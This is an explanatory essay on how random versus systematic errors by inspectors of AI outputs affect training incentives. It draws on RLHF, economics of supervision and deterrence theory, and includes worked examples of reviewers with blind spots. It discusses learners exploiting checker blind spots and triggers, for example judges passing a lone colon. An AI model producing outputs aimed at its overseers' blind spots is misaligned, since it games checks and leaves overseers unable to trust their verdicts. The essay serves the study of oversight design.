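# Random noise versus systematic blind spots in human inspection of AI outputs

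## What inspectors of AI outputs do, and two ways they can be wrong

In human inspection of AI outputs, people judge whether the text, code or actions that an AI system produces are acceptable. Developers train their systems on these judgements, and organisations rely on them to catch faults in finished work. Some of the inspectors' mistakes are random, like slips of the pen. Others recur whenever an output has a particular feature, because the inspector cannot see what is wrong with outputs of that sort or never thinks to look. Both kinds lower an inspector's accuracy, and they can't be told apart from an accuracy figure alone. But they may have quite different effects on an author that adapts to the inspector, as an AI system does in training.

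Contractors do much of the judging that feeds into training. The journalist Joseph Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that contractors read ChatGPT users' real prompts to improve OpenAI's models. They rate and criticise the chatbot's answers, checking, for instance, that the answers do not flatter the user. OpenAI's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom review other contractors' work, according to Cox (2026) in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Anthropic states in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it uses crowd workers from outside platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour).

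Checks of finished work are most familiar from software, where a reviewer reads a proposed change to a program and either passes it or sends it back. AI has put this system under strain. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, used 24 interviews and 2,590 survey answers from one large software company. The study found that AI-assisted writing adds to reviewers' burden because of the number and size of the changes, and because programmers take too little responsibility for them. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. A vendor of AI review tools sponsored the survey, so its results deserve some caution. In it, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated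 changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The survey also found that 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those same agents wrote.

An inspector is anyone or anything that judges whether an output is acceptable, including a test program or a second AI model that stands in for a human judge. The inspection rate is the share of outputs, or of working time, that an inspector looks at. A low inspection rate leaves many outputs unjudged, which is a different problem from judging outputs badly. Economists have studied low inspection rates in firms, where those at the top can lose influence as instructions and checks pass through layers of a hierarchy (control loss). According to a result called the random-supervision guarantee, unannounced spot checks can keep everyone working however many layers there are.

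### How ratings become a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers collect human preferences because nobody can model human wishes precisely enough to optimise for them directly. The recorded choices serve as a proxy for those wishes. In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes the kinds of output that receive high rewards more frequent. The system being trained is called the learner.

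*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually shortened to RLHF, into reward modelling and fine-tuning. For the reward modelling, raters see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a separate AI model, the reward model, to those picks. The reward model gives every output a score r, and the fitting adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices as well as possible. In the formula that *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, the chance that raters prefer output y₁ to output y₂ for a prompt x is

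P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two outputs with equal scores have an even chance of winning. An output that leads by 2 points should win about 88% of the time.

During fine-tuning, the reward model takes the raters' place. It scores the learner's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and the rest less likely. The raters need not see any of these answers. The reward model's only evidence about quality is what the raters chose, so if they regularly prefer the wrong thing, that preference can become part of the reward.

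A fixed inspector judges the same way the whole time the learner trains. A reward model that developers fit once, to preferences collected beforehand, is fixed in the strictest sense, because it gives the same answer the same score throughout training. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* calls this offline RLHF and contrasts it with online RLHF, where developers collect more preferences during training. The new preferences update the reward model, but if they come from the same people with the same habits of judgment, those people may still be a fixed inspector for practical purposes.

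Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no reward model. A program or an AI judge marks each answer 1 or 0, usually by comparing it with an answer key or running it against tests. The model being trained writes several answers to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Much of the precise theory of inspector error comes from this setting, where researchers can often set up tasks with a known right answer and check every verdict against it.

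### Wrong acceptance and wrong rejection

An inspector can pass a bad output, which is a wrong acceptance, or reject a good one, which is a wrong rejection. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers, gives examples of both. AI judges have approved a response consisting of a single colon, and a checker that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2".

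Machine-learning papers call a wrong acceptance a false positive, because in training the positive verdict is the one that earns the reward. In a criminal trial, the positive verdict is guilt, so a false positive is the conviction of an innocent person, and a wrong acceptance corresponds to a mistaken acquittal, which is a false negative. Tools that search code for bugs follow the same convention as courts, since a positive is a bug found and a missed bug is a false negative. Anyone who reads both the enforcement and training literatures has to check each time which verdict counts as positive.

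The rates have exact definitions. In Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, the rate of wrong acceptance is the probability of a positive verdict given that the output is bad, and the rate of wrong rejection is the probability of a negative verdict given that it is good. The first of these is easy to confuse with the share of bad work among everything that passes, which also depends on how much bad work came in. Rad and colleagues combine the two rates in one number, known in statistics as Youden's index:

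J = 1 − (rate of wrong acceptance) − (rate of wrong rejection)

A perfect inspector has J = 1. An inspector who tosses a coin has J = 0, and one who reverses every correct verdict has J = −1. Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two real checkers on a standard set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones, so its J is about 0.90. An AI judge wrongly rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones, so its J is about 0.50.

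All of this assumes that there is a fact about whether the output is good, and somebody has to choose the standard. Gupta and Joshi point out that accepting a correct final answer reached through faulty steps is not an error if only the answer matters, but is one if the reasoning was supposed to be valid. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, explicitly states a similar assumption in its *Cognitive Science* research agenda, that outputs have a quality someone could know in theory even when raters cannot discern it immediately.

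### Random and systematic error

An inspector's errors are random if, given whether an output is actually good or bad, nothing else about the output or the question it answers changes the chance of an error. Otherwise, they are systematic. For example, if the errors are random, the inspector is equally likely to misjudge any bad output. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random noise this way, as conditionally independent of the question and output given the true verdict.

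- A random error is a mistake whose chance depends only on whether the output is truly good or bad. The chance may differ between good outputs and bad ones, so an inspector can wrongly accept 30% of bad work, wrongly reject 5% of good work, and still err at random.
- A systematic error is a mistake whose chance depends on some other feature, so that it recurs with that feature.
- A trigger is the feature of an output that sets off a systematic error, such as a keyword, a format or a type of fault.
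- A blind spot is a set of bad outputs that the inspector always, or nearly always, accepts.

Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that found a blind spot in an automatic checker for mathematics. The checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or larger. This flaw did not cause it to accept the same error when the correct answer was smaller.

Random errors, in the sense used here, can be deliberate and frequent. A contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox of either choosing between outputs at random or deliberately picking the worst. Choosing at random puts J at about zero, and picking the worst pushes it towards −1. Someone who always picked the worse output would still count as a random inspector under the definition, because their chance of error would always be 100% and so would not vary with anything about the outputs beyond their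 quality.

An inspector that is a program with no element of chance gives the same output the same verdict every time. Its errors depend only on the output, so strictly speaking they are never random. In practice, the errors may be so scattered, with no describable feature in common, that a learner can repeat one only by repeating the exact output. Treating them as random is then an approximation, and its accuracy depends on what the learner can pick up. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic wrong acceptance exploitable when the learner can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A trigger in the question may be as regular as any other and still be out of the learner's reach, because someone else sets the question.

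### Two reviewers with the same average

Two hypothetical code reviewers, Ruth and Simon, each miss 30% of all bugs. Ruth misses bugs at random. Simon misses every timing bug, a kind that appears only when two parts of a program access the same data at the same time, and catches all other bugs. Neither reviewer rejects a correct change.

Suppose each inspector reviews the same 1,000 changes, of which 200 contain one bug each, and 60 of those bugs are timing bugs. Ruth's figures are expected averages.

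| Reviewer | Timing bugs passed (of 60) | Other bugs passed (of 140) | All bugs passed (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Simon | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Both reviewers judge 940 of the 1,000 changes correctly. Each has a wrong-acceptance rate of 30%, a wrong-rejection rate of zero and a J of 0.7, and about 7% of the changes each one passes are faulty. A manager who looked only at these totals would have no reason to prefer either reviewer, but the conditional test distinguishes them. If a change has a bug, learning that it is a timing bug leaves Ruth's chance of passing the change at 30% but raises Simon's from 30% to 100%.

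Simon's 30% depends partly on which bugs the authors write. If timing bugs made up 90% of all bugs, Simon would pass 90% of faulty changes and Ruth would still pass 30%. If the authors stopped writing timing bugs, Simon would pass no faulty changes. Egashira and colleagues include this difference in their definitions. A random inspector's error rates stay constant throughout training, whereas a systematic inspector's can change because the learner may come to trigger the errors or to avoid them.

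The difference between Ruth's random errors and Simon's blind spot could matter when the author of the code is a learner and the reviewer's verdicts are its reward. It is an old worry that human authors will hide faults where they know a reviewer doesn't look, and the people who manage AI raters share it. An internal document that Cox obtained instructs reviewers not to tell raters why they suspect them of using AI, because "it is easier for them to hide if they know what you look for". A learner need not have any wish to hide. Training makes accepted outputs more likely, and it is not obvious in advance whether that is enough to push the code towards timing bugs. Rad and colleagues modelled the inspector's errors as flips with set probabilities, like Ruth's, and asked whether such noise changes only the speed of learning or also where it ends up. Egashira and colleagues object that practical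 checkers often resemble Simon, and that an average error rate measured before training does not settle how training will turn out.

Ruth and Simon are at opposite ends of a scale. A third reviewer, Clara, misses 80% of timing bugs and about 9% of the others. That makes 48 timing bugs and 12 other bugs, or 60 in all, so her average miss rate is the same as theirs. Her errors are systematic under the test, since the kind of bug changes her chance of missing it, but she does not have a complete blind spot, because she still catches one timing bug in five. One way to place an inspector on the scale is to subtract the miss rate without the feature from the miss rate with it, which gives 0 for Ruth, about 0.71 for Clara and 1 for Simon. The position may matter a good deal. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, as Gupta and Joshi summarise them, the learner did not exploit a trigger that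 fired only half the time. That result comes from a single planted error in an arithmetic task and sets no general threshold, but it is a reason not to treat every uneven inspector like Simon.

The same person can make both kinds of error. A reviewer who has never worked with parallel programs may miss every timing bug and, when tired, a random tenth of the other bugs as well. Out of the same 200 bugs, that is 60 timing bugs plus 14 others, a miss rate of 37%, and the total doesn't show how much of it is systematic. AISI lists idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots as sources of systematic error in human ratings, but only studies of real evaluators can establish how much of their error is systematic. Limited attention can also cause random error, as when a rater's mind wanders now and then. It causes systematic error when a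 rater always stops halfway through long answers and so misses any faults in the second half.

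## Why unannounced spot checks can work at any scale

Some of the contractors who judge AI outputs review other contractors' judgements, and somebody has to check the reviewers too. Any organisation too large for one person to watch has this problem. Economists met it when they asked what limits a firm's size. One answer was that owners lose control as they add layers of supervisors between themselves and the work. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, replied that this depends on how the supervisors check, and that the number of layers need not matter if workers cannot tell when someone is watching.

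### A fixed loss at every layer

*Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) illustrates how control shrinks across layers. If 90% of the instructions from the top reach a middle manager intact, and 95% of those reach the worker intact, the worker receives 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of what the top intended. Each further layer multiplies the result by another number below one.

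Williamson had experiments on rumour in mind. In one, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's drawing, and the last version was recognisably a cat. Williamson expected losses of this kind even where subordinates fully share their superiors' aims, and worse losses where they don't.

Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, sets out the simplest version of the model. Every manager has s subordinates, a number known as the span of control. A firm with n layers, counting the owner at the top and the production workers at the bottom, has sⁿ⁻¹ production workers. Each layer preserves a fraction ā of the output, so total output is

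y = (ā s)ⁿ⁻¹

and each production worker contributes āⁿ⁻¹, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The wage bill per production worker does not shrink, because the firm still pays everyone in full and pays managers more than workers. Suppose that each manager has five subordinates, each layer preserves 90% of output, wages double from one level to the next, and a full unit of output sells for three times a production worker's wage. Profit is then highest with 3,125 production workers. One more layer would give the firm 15,625, each bringing in about 1.59 times a worker's wage and costing about 1.66 times that wage once the managers' pay is included.

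The model's weakness, as Mookherjee points out, is that it does not explain ā. Calvo and Wellisz replace ā with people's choices.

### The worker's choice

In the model, a worker chooses what share of the week, a, to work, where a is between 0 and 1. The firm's earnings from the worker rise in proportion to a. Working longer is also a greater burden on the worker, and this burden grows faster as a approaches 1.

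Supervisors divide their time equally among their subordinates. The more supervisor time there is per worker, the greater the chance p that a supervisor finds out how much a particular worker worked. Calvo and Wellisz write this as p = g(supervisor time per worker), where g is zero when there is no supervision and rises with the time available. If the supervisor finds out, the firm pays the worker only for the share of the week worked, which is a times the full wage w. If not, the firm presumes a full week and pays w. The worker therefore chooses a to maximise

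p·u(wa) + (1 − p)·u(w) − v(a)

where u is the value the worker places on earnings and v is the burden of the work. With p at zero, working brings no extra pay and the worker does nothing. Raising p raises a. The firm also has to offer a wage good enough for workers to take the job at all, so it cannot save itself from idle workers by paying nothing.

For example, suppose the full wage is 5, workers value money at face value, and the burden of working a share a of the week is a²/2. An owner who supervises five workers alone has a one in five chance of observing each of them. A worker is paid 5a if observed and 5 if not, so expected pay is 0.2 × 5a + 0.8 × 5, or 4 + a. Subtracting the burden leaves 4 + a − a²/2, which is highest at a = 1. So every worker works the full week, even though there is an 80% chance that the owner won't observe them.

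If a full week's work brings in 10, these five workers earn the firm 50 and cost it 25, for a profit of 25. If the owner instead hires ten workers at the same wage, each worker's chance of being observed falls to one in ten, and each does best by working half the week. Revenue stays at 50 while wages rise to 47.5. With twenty workers, each working a quarter of the week, the firm makes a heavy loss. An owner who supervises alone can't keep expanding for long, whatever the wage, because the chance of observing any one worker falls towards zero as the workforce grows.

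### Copying the arrangement at every layer

The solution is to hire supervisors. Calvo and Wellisz assume that supervisors have the same preferences as production workers, so they would also rather not work. Like production workers, they are observed at random from above and lose pay if they are seen shirking.

The owner of the five-worker firm could promote all five to supervisor at the same wage and give each of them five new workers. The owner would still have a one-in-five chance of observing each supervisor, so the supervisors would spend the full week supervising. Each new worker would therefore also have a one-in-five chance of being observed, and would work the full week too. For each promotion, the firm loses the 10 that the promoted worker used to produce but gains 25 after wages from the five new workers. That is a net gain of 15 per promotion, or 75 in all, and the firm can repeat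 the process with the 25 workers now at the bottom.

| Layers of hired supervisors | Production workers | Hired supervisors | Revenue | Wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 25 | 5 | 250 | 150 | 100 |
| 2 | 125 | 30 | 1,250 | 775 | 475 |
| 3 | 625 | 155 | 6,250 | 3,900 | 2,350 |

The general proof, which Mookherjee outlines, follows the same steps without requiring anyone to work a full week. Let n\* be the best number of workers for an owner who supervises alone, a\* the share of the week they work, W\* their expected pay and π₁ the owner's profit. P is the revenue from one full week of work, which is also what the owner could earn by producing alone. A hired supervisor who works only a\* of the week can watch a\*n\* people as closely as the owner watches n\*, so the firm assigns each supervisor that many. Adding a new bottom layer of M workers means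 promoting M/(a\*n\*) of the old ones, and profit changes by

Pa\*(M − M/(a\*n\*)) − W\*M = (M/n\*)(π₁ − P)

If the owner does better by hiring workers than by working alone, π₁ is greater than P and every new layer adds to profit. The same condition ensures that a\*n\* is greater than 1, so each layer is larger than the one above it, the additions keep growing, and profit has no upper limit. This may not be the best way to run a large firm, but the best way must be at least as profitable.

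Unlike in Williamson's model, slack among supervisors does not build up across layers here. Supervisors who work 80% of the week get 80% as many subordinates, so each subordinate is as likely to be observed as under a supervisor who works the full week. This requires more supervisors, whose cost the formula already includes. The random-supervision guarantee is that a production worker under ten layers of supervision works as much as one directly under the owner.

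### When workers know who is watching, and when

The result depends on workers not knowing when they will be checked. Calvo and Wellisz also considered workers who know in advance when a supervisor will be watching and work only at those times. Mookherjee explains that each hour of production then requires an hour of a supervisor's time, which requires an hour from the supervisor's own superior, and so on up to the owner. If every worker is to work half the week, the owner has time for only two workers, however many supervisors are in between. When checks are unannounced, workers could be watched at any time during the week, so one supervisor can keep several people working.

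In their 1978 paper, Calvo and Wellisz are a little more cautious about this second case than about the first. They conclude that loss of control "may" limit the firm's size when employees know when they will be checked.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn say that the result survives only through "brave additional assumptions", and that Camacho and White (1981), in *A Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size*, refuted it mathematically. Mookherjee, writing almost three decades after Camacho and White, still presents the result as sound. The replication argument is short enough to check by hand, and its conclusion follows from its premises. The more serious doubt is whether those premises resemble a real organisation.

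Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also worry about losing control through miscommunication. In their simulation, the subordinate is honest and obedient, and the only problem is garbled communication between two adjacent layers. In eight of ten runs of 100 decision periods, control collapsed suddenly and did not recover. These collapses occurred only after they assumed that poor requests for information bring disproportionately poor answers; with a proportional relationship, control varied but did not collapse. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that collapse is inevitable, though it is a reminder that spot checks make people work without making instructions clearer.

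### What the model takes for granted about supervisors

In the model, p is an inspection rate. Idle workers receive full pay only when nobody finds out how much they worked, since several assumptions rule out a supervisor looking at their work and misjudging it.

- An observation reveals the true effort. A supervisor either learns exactly what share of the week somebody worked or learns nothing.
- Supervisors pass on what they learn honestly.
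- Effort is a single number. Workers can choose how much to shirk, but there is no choice of where to shirk.
- The chance of observation depends on the supervisor's time and not on anything the worker does.

The third of these is easy to overlook, but a single number for effort can't show which parts of a job someone neglects. An author who submits code to Simon, the hypothetical reviewer who misses every timing bug, can neglect timing bugs and take care over everything else, an option that these workers lack. Someone who neglects one part of the job could have the same a as someone who does the whole job a little carelessly, but only the first would gain from knowing the reviewer's habits.

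### Which assumptions later economists relaxed

Calvo and Wellisz assume that each superior can observe how much time a supervisor works. This assumption is generous, since it's often harder to tell whether someone is supervising well than whether someone is producing. Datta, in *On Control Losses in Hierarchies* (1996), notes that most studies had treated supervisory effort as observable, although imperfectly. According to Mookherjee, Datta instead judges supervisors by the output of the workers under them. The replication argument still holds under plausible conditions. Tsumagari (1999) instead gives supervisors overlapping areas of responsibility, so that the firm can compare one supervisor's reports with a neighbour's. Such a firm can expand sideways without adding layers, and its size again has no upper limit under reasonable conditions.

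*Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy* (Qian, 1994) combines the models of Williamson and of Calvo and Wellisz. In the combined model, an employee caught below the required effort receives nothing, so working is worthwhile only if the wage times the chance of observation at least covers the burden of the effort. If a supervisor with s subordinates observes each with probability 1/s, the lowest sufficient wage is s times that burden, so doubling the number of subordinates doubles the wage.

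Qian also changed how effort turns into revenue. Calvo and Wellisz multiply the number of production workers by those workers' own effort. Qian also multiplies by the effort of every layer above them, so the share of potential revenue the firm earns shrinks with each added layer, as in Williamson's model. If everyone works at 90%, ten layers leave 35% of the potential revenue and fifty leave about 0.5%. According to Mookherjee, this limits the firm's size whenever full effort is impossible, but not if people can only work fully or not at all. Mookherjee objects that the model doesn't explain why a supervisor's effort should affect revenue other than through the people supervised. Goubko and Mishin, in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms* (2008), read Qian differently and report that profit keeps rising with size. On either reading, the extra loss in Qian's model is an assumption about production,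 and it gives little reason to doubt the power of unannounced checks.

Dishonest reports are a more direct threat. Tirole (1986) studied an employer, a worker and a supervisor who may take bribes. The worker knows whether conditions are good or bad, and when they are good, could slack off and claim they were bad. To prevent this, the employer pays a bonus for high output. If the supervisor reports proof that conditions are good, the employer doesn't need to pay the bonus, so the worker has a reason to bribe the supervisor to hide the proof.

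The employer can respond by rewarding the supervisor for producing such proof, and by shrinking the bonus so that there is less to bribe for. But the reward makes the supervisor's pay depend on whether any proof turns up, and a supervisor who dislikes risk wants compensation for that. The smaller bonus gives the worker less reason to make an effort. If the supervisor doesn't mind risk, the employer loses nothing. Hiring the supervisor can still be worthwhile even when the loss is large.

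It is less clear whether collusion limits a firm's growth. Mookherjee describes an example of Datta's in which it does, because the firm deters collusion by comparing audit reports from successive layers, and the reports are less likely to contradict each other as the firm gets larger. Tsumagari's firm grows sideways, and collusion does not limit its size. Mookherjee concludes that economists still lack a workable model that derives a firm's size from supervision and collusion.

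These variants change how hard supervisors work, how their effort affects revenue and whether they tell the truth, but not how well they judge. Tirole's supervisor may find no proof, or may hide it, but can't fabricate any and never finds proof of something false. Goubko and Mishin acknowledge that monitoring may be imperfect, but analyze only the case in which managers learn their subordinates' true efforts and report them accurately. The guarantee therefore covers inspectors who seldom look, but leaves open what happens to the incentive when an inspector looks, reports honestly and is wrong.

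## What each kind of error does to the incentive to comply

Breath tests, tax audits and court rulings can all be wrong, so economists of law enforcement could not assume, as Calvo and Wellisz did, that inspectors correctly judge everything they inspect. These economists found that random mistakes reduce the penalty a violator expects by a fixed factor. Systematic mistakes reduce it by different amounts for different violations, which matters a great deal if violators can choose which violation to commit.

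### The enforcement condition

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) describes a basic model in which a violation brings a gain g, and the authorities catch a violator with probability p and impose a fine f. Someone who cares only about the average outcome commits the violation if g is greater than the expected fine, pf.

To add mistakes, Polinsky and Shavell imagine police who stop drivers at random and test their breath. The test may read too low and clear a drunk driver, or read too high and convict a sober one. Let p be the chance of being stopped, m the rate of wrong acceptance and r the rate of wrong rejection. A drunk driver expects to lose p(1 − m)f, and a sober driver expects to lose prf. Driving drunk therefore pays only if

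g > p(1 − m)f − prf = (1 − m − r)pf = J·p·f

J is the same number that Rad and colleagues use to describe automatic checkers. The right-hand side is the net expected penalty, or how much more a violator expects to lose than someone who complies. Polinsky and Shavell credit the economist Ivan Png with first emphasising, in 1986, that both kinds of mistake reduce this penalty.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derive the same condition for an AI system in training. They are careful about the word "incentive": a learner has an incentive to do something only in the sense that the training signal makes that behaviour more likely. In their model, an auditor sends a share p of the learner's answers to a judge, and training discourages bad answers when

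p(1 − 2ε) · J · (reward for a pass − reward for a fail) > Ω

The gap between the two rewards corresponds to the fine, and Ω is any extra reward that bad answers bring. ε is the chance that an attempt at a good answer produces a bad one, or the reverse. A higher ε makes the learner harder to steer, because its choices have less influence on what it produces. When ε is zero, the condition matches the one for drivers.

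### Why rejecting good work also weakens the incentive

Missed violations and wrong rejections both weaken the incentive to comply, which depends on the difference between what happens to violators and what happens to everyone else. Missed violations narrow that difference by letting some violators escape penalties. Wrong rejections add to the number of penalties, but they also narrow the difference because they penalize good work.

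Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, give an example in which an offender has a 50% chance of being convicted and fined $50. The expected fine is $25, which deters anyone who would gain less than that from offending. If courts also convict 10% of innocent people, an innocent person's expected fine is $5. Offending then adds only $20 to the expected fine, which no longer deters people who would gain between $20 and $25.

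The legal economist Henrik Lando disputed how far this argument reaches. His *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* (2006) distinguished convicting someone for a lawful act from convicting the wrong person for a real crime. Lando argued that the risk of mistaken identity cancels out of the comparison because committing a crime does not protect anyone from being blamed for somebody else's, so offenders and innocent people both face that risk. Garoupa and Rizzolli reply that whenever a court convicts the wrong person, the real offender goes free. If this lowers the chance of correctly convicting an offender from 50% to 40%, the threshold is $20 again. Mungan (2017), in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, found no consensus on the question among economists.

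An inspector who fails a good piece of code has misjudged the work, not its author, so Png's argument is the relevant one for most inspection of outputs. Even then, the two errors have equal weight only if the inspector looks at good and bad work equally often. *The Effect of Type-1 Error on Deterrence* objects that courts are generally less likely to try someone who acted lawfully, which makes wrongful convictions matter less. If an inspector examines a share q₁ of bad outputs and q₂ of good ones, a violation pays only if

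g > [q₁(1 − m) − q₂r]f

Agarwal and colleagues reach an expression of this form for a scheme in which a judge reviews every answer that an auditor flags, plus a random share of the rest. They point out that random review alone does not make good answers the better choice, even though it gives every bad answer some chance of exposure. Suppose the judge reviews 10% of unflagged answers, and a poor auditor flags 5% of bad answers and 40% of good ones. The judge then reviews 14.5% of the bad answers and 46% of the good ones. If the judge errs 30% of the time in each direction, it penalizes about 10% of bad answers and 14% of good ones, so the learner does better by answering badly even though the judge is usually right.

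Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested both kinds of error in a laboratory in Milan. Students started with €10 and chose whether to take another €10 from an anonymous partner. The fine was also €10, so with perfect enforcement a thief gained nothing. The first experiment had 48 participants, each of whom faced all of these conditions:

| Thieves wrongly acquitted | Honest people wrongly fined | J | Share who stole |
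|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 29.2% |
| 50% | 0% | 0.5 | 81.3% |
| 0% | 50% | 0.5 | 86.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 0.5 | 77.1% |

Theft rose sharply whichever error the experimenters introduced. The design makes a big jump likely, because theft and honesty pay exactly the same under perfect enforcement, and any error makes theft pay more on average. Even so, between 14% and 23% of choices in the conditions with errors were honest.

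In a second experiment, 144 students each made a single choice. With wrong fines, 91.7% stole, compared with 75.0% with wrong acquittals. Risk aversion can explain the difference. With wrong fines, a thief was certain to finish with €10, while an honest person had an even chance of finishing with nothing. With wrong acquittals, honesty was the safe option. When Rizzolli and Stanca changed the starting sums to make the gain from theft equally valuable in both conditions, they found no sign that wrong fines weakened deterrence more than wrong acquittals did. The equal weights in J are therefore exact only under indifference to risk, which describes training that maximises average reward better than it describes people.

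### How much random error a scheme can absorb

Suppose an author gains 1 by skipping some necessary work and loses 20 if an inspector rejects the result, and 10% of results are inspected. With a perfect inspector, the expected penalty for skipping the work is 0.1 × 20 = 2, which is more than the gain, so the author does better to comply. If the inspector misses 30% of violations at random, the expected penalty falls to 1.4, and complying is still better. If the inspector misses 60%, it falls to 0.8, and skipping the work becomes the better choice.

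More inspection can make up for this. Raising the rate from 10% to 12.5% brings the expected penalty back to the break-even point, 0.4 × 0.125 × 20 = 1. Keeping the old rate and raising the penalty from 20 to 25 would do the same. In general, the lowest sufficient inspection rate is g/(J·f).

| Random misses | J | Expected penalty at a 10% inspection rate | Lowest sufficient inspection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
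| 0% | 1 | 2.0 | 5% |
| 30% | 0.7 | 1.4 | 7.1% |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.1 | 100% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | None |

An inspector who misses 90% of violations can still keep authors honest by checking half of the work, provided the misses are random and good work always passes.

Wrong rejections also reduce this margin. An inspector who misses 30% of violations and rejects 20% of good work has a J of 0.5. At a 10% inspection rate, violators expect to lose 1.4 and compliant authors 0.4, so the difference only matches the gain of 1. Raising the penalty would widen the difference, but it would also increase compliant authors' expected loss. Polinsky and Shavell note that mistaken convictions discourage even people who would have behaved properly from taking part in an activity at all.

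The penalty gives no incentive to comply when random error brings J to zero or below. At zero, good and bad work are equally likely to be rejected, so the penalty doesn't affect the choice. If J is negative, good work is more likely to be rejected than bad work, so a higher penalty makes complying less attractive.

A positive J can also be too small, because the inspection rate and the penalty both have limits. The rate cannot exceed 100% and usually has to stay far below it. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the fine cannot exceed the violator's wealth. With a maximum rate of 10% and a maximum penalty of 20, the scheme in the example needs a J of at least 0.5. According to Polinsky and Shavell, errors could raise or lower the best inspection rate, because they increase the amount of inspection needed for a given effect but also reduce what each inspection achieves.

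The inspection rate may also depend on the inspector's own incentives. In the game that Agarwal and colleagues study, the auditor earns a reward for catching bad answers, but each audit lowers its payoff. When the learner behaves better, there is less to catch, so the auditor has less reason to look. A manager who wants a steady inspection rate may have to pay inspectors even when they find nothing.

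### When the miss rate depends on the violation

So far, the author has had one way to violate. Now suppose there are several kinds of violation, and the inspector misses a share mₖ of kind k. If kind k brings a gain gₖ, it pays when

gₖ > (1 − mₖ − r)pf

Compliance is the best choice only if no kind of violation brings a gain greater than its expected penalty. When all kinds bring the same gain, what matters is the highest miss rate, not the average. When the gains differ, the weak point may be a kind that the inspector covers fairly well but that is unusually profitable. In the example, if the inspector misses only 10% of some kind of violation, the expected penalty is 1.8, which would not deter someone who gains 1.9 from the violation.

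The three hypothetical code reviewers each miss 30% of the original mix of bugs. Suppose an author can save 1 by skipping the work that prevents timing bugs, or 1 by skipping the work that prevents some other kind. The penalty is still 20 and the inspection rate is still 10%.

| Reviewer | Expected penalty for a timing bug | Expected penalty for another bug | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, who misses 30% of everything | 1.4 | 1.4 | Compliance |
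| Clara, who misses 80% of timing bugs and about 9% of others | 0.4 | About 1.8 | Timing bugs |
| Simon, who misses only timing bugs, and all of them | 0 | 2.0 | Timing bugs |

Only Ruth's authors have reason to be careful, although a manager who put the average miss rate into the formula would get 1.4 for each reviewer. The manager could get Clara's authors to comply by raising the inspection rate to 25%, where a timing bug has an expected penalty of 1. No inspection rate or penalty would work for Simon's authors, because both are multiplied by his chance of catching a timing bug, which is zero. Simon is stricter than Ruth on every other kind of bug, but this gives his authors no reason to avoid timing bugs.

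If an inspector also rejects good work at random, a blind spot is worse than no inspection. Bad work inside it always passes, while good work sometimes fails, so J for that kind of violation is −r. With a 10% rate of wrong rejection, compliant authors in the example expect to lose 0.2, while authors whose violations fall in the blind spot lose nothing. Agarwal and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that, on every question, the judge is more likely to reject a bad answer than a good one. That assumption is reasonable for a judge whose errors are random, but it fails in a blind spot.

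Enforcement economists have long known that violators choose among violations. Polinsky and Shavell suggest putting more police resources into kidnappings where the victim dies, to deter kidnappers from also killing their victims. They also describe something close to a blind spot. The damage from a factory's pollution depends on whether the factory has a scrubber, a device that cleans its exhaust, and on how well the staff maintain it. An inspector can easily see the scrubber but may not be able to check its maintenance. If the law requires only what inspectors can verify, the firm has too little reason to maintain the scrubber. Making the firm pay for the harm, whatever the cause, solves this problem, but only if someone can measure the harm.

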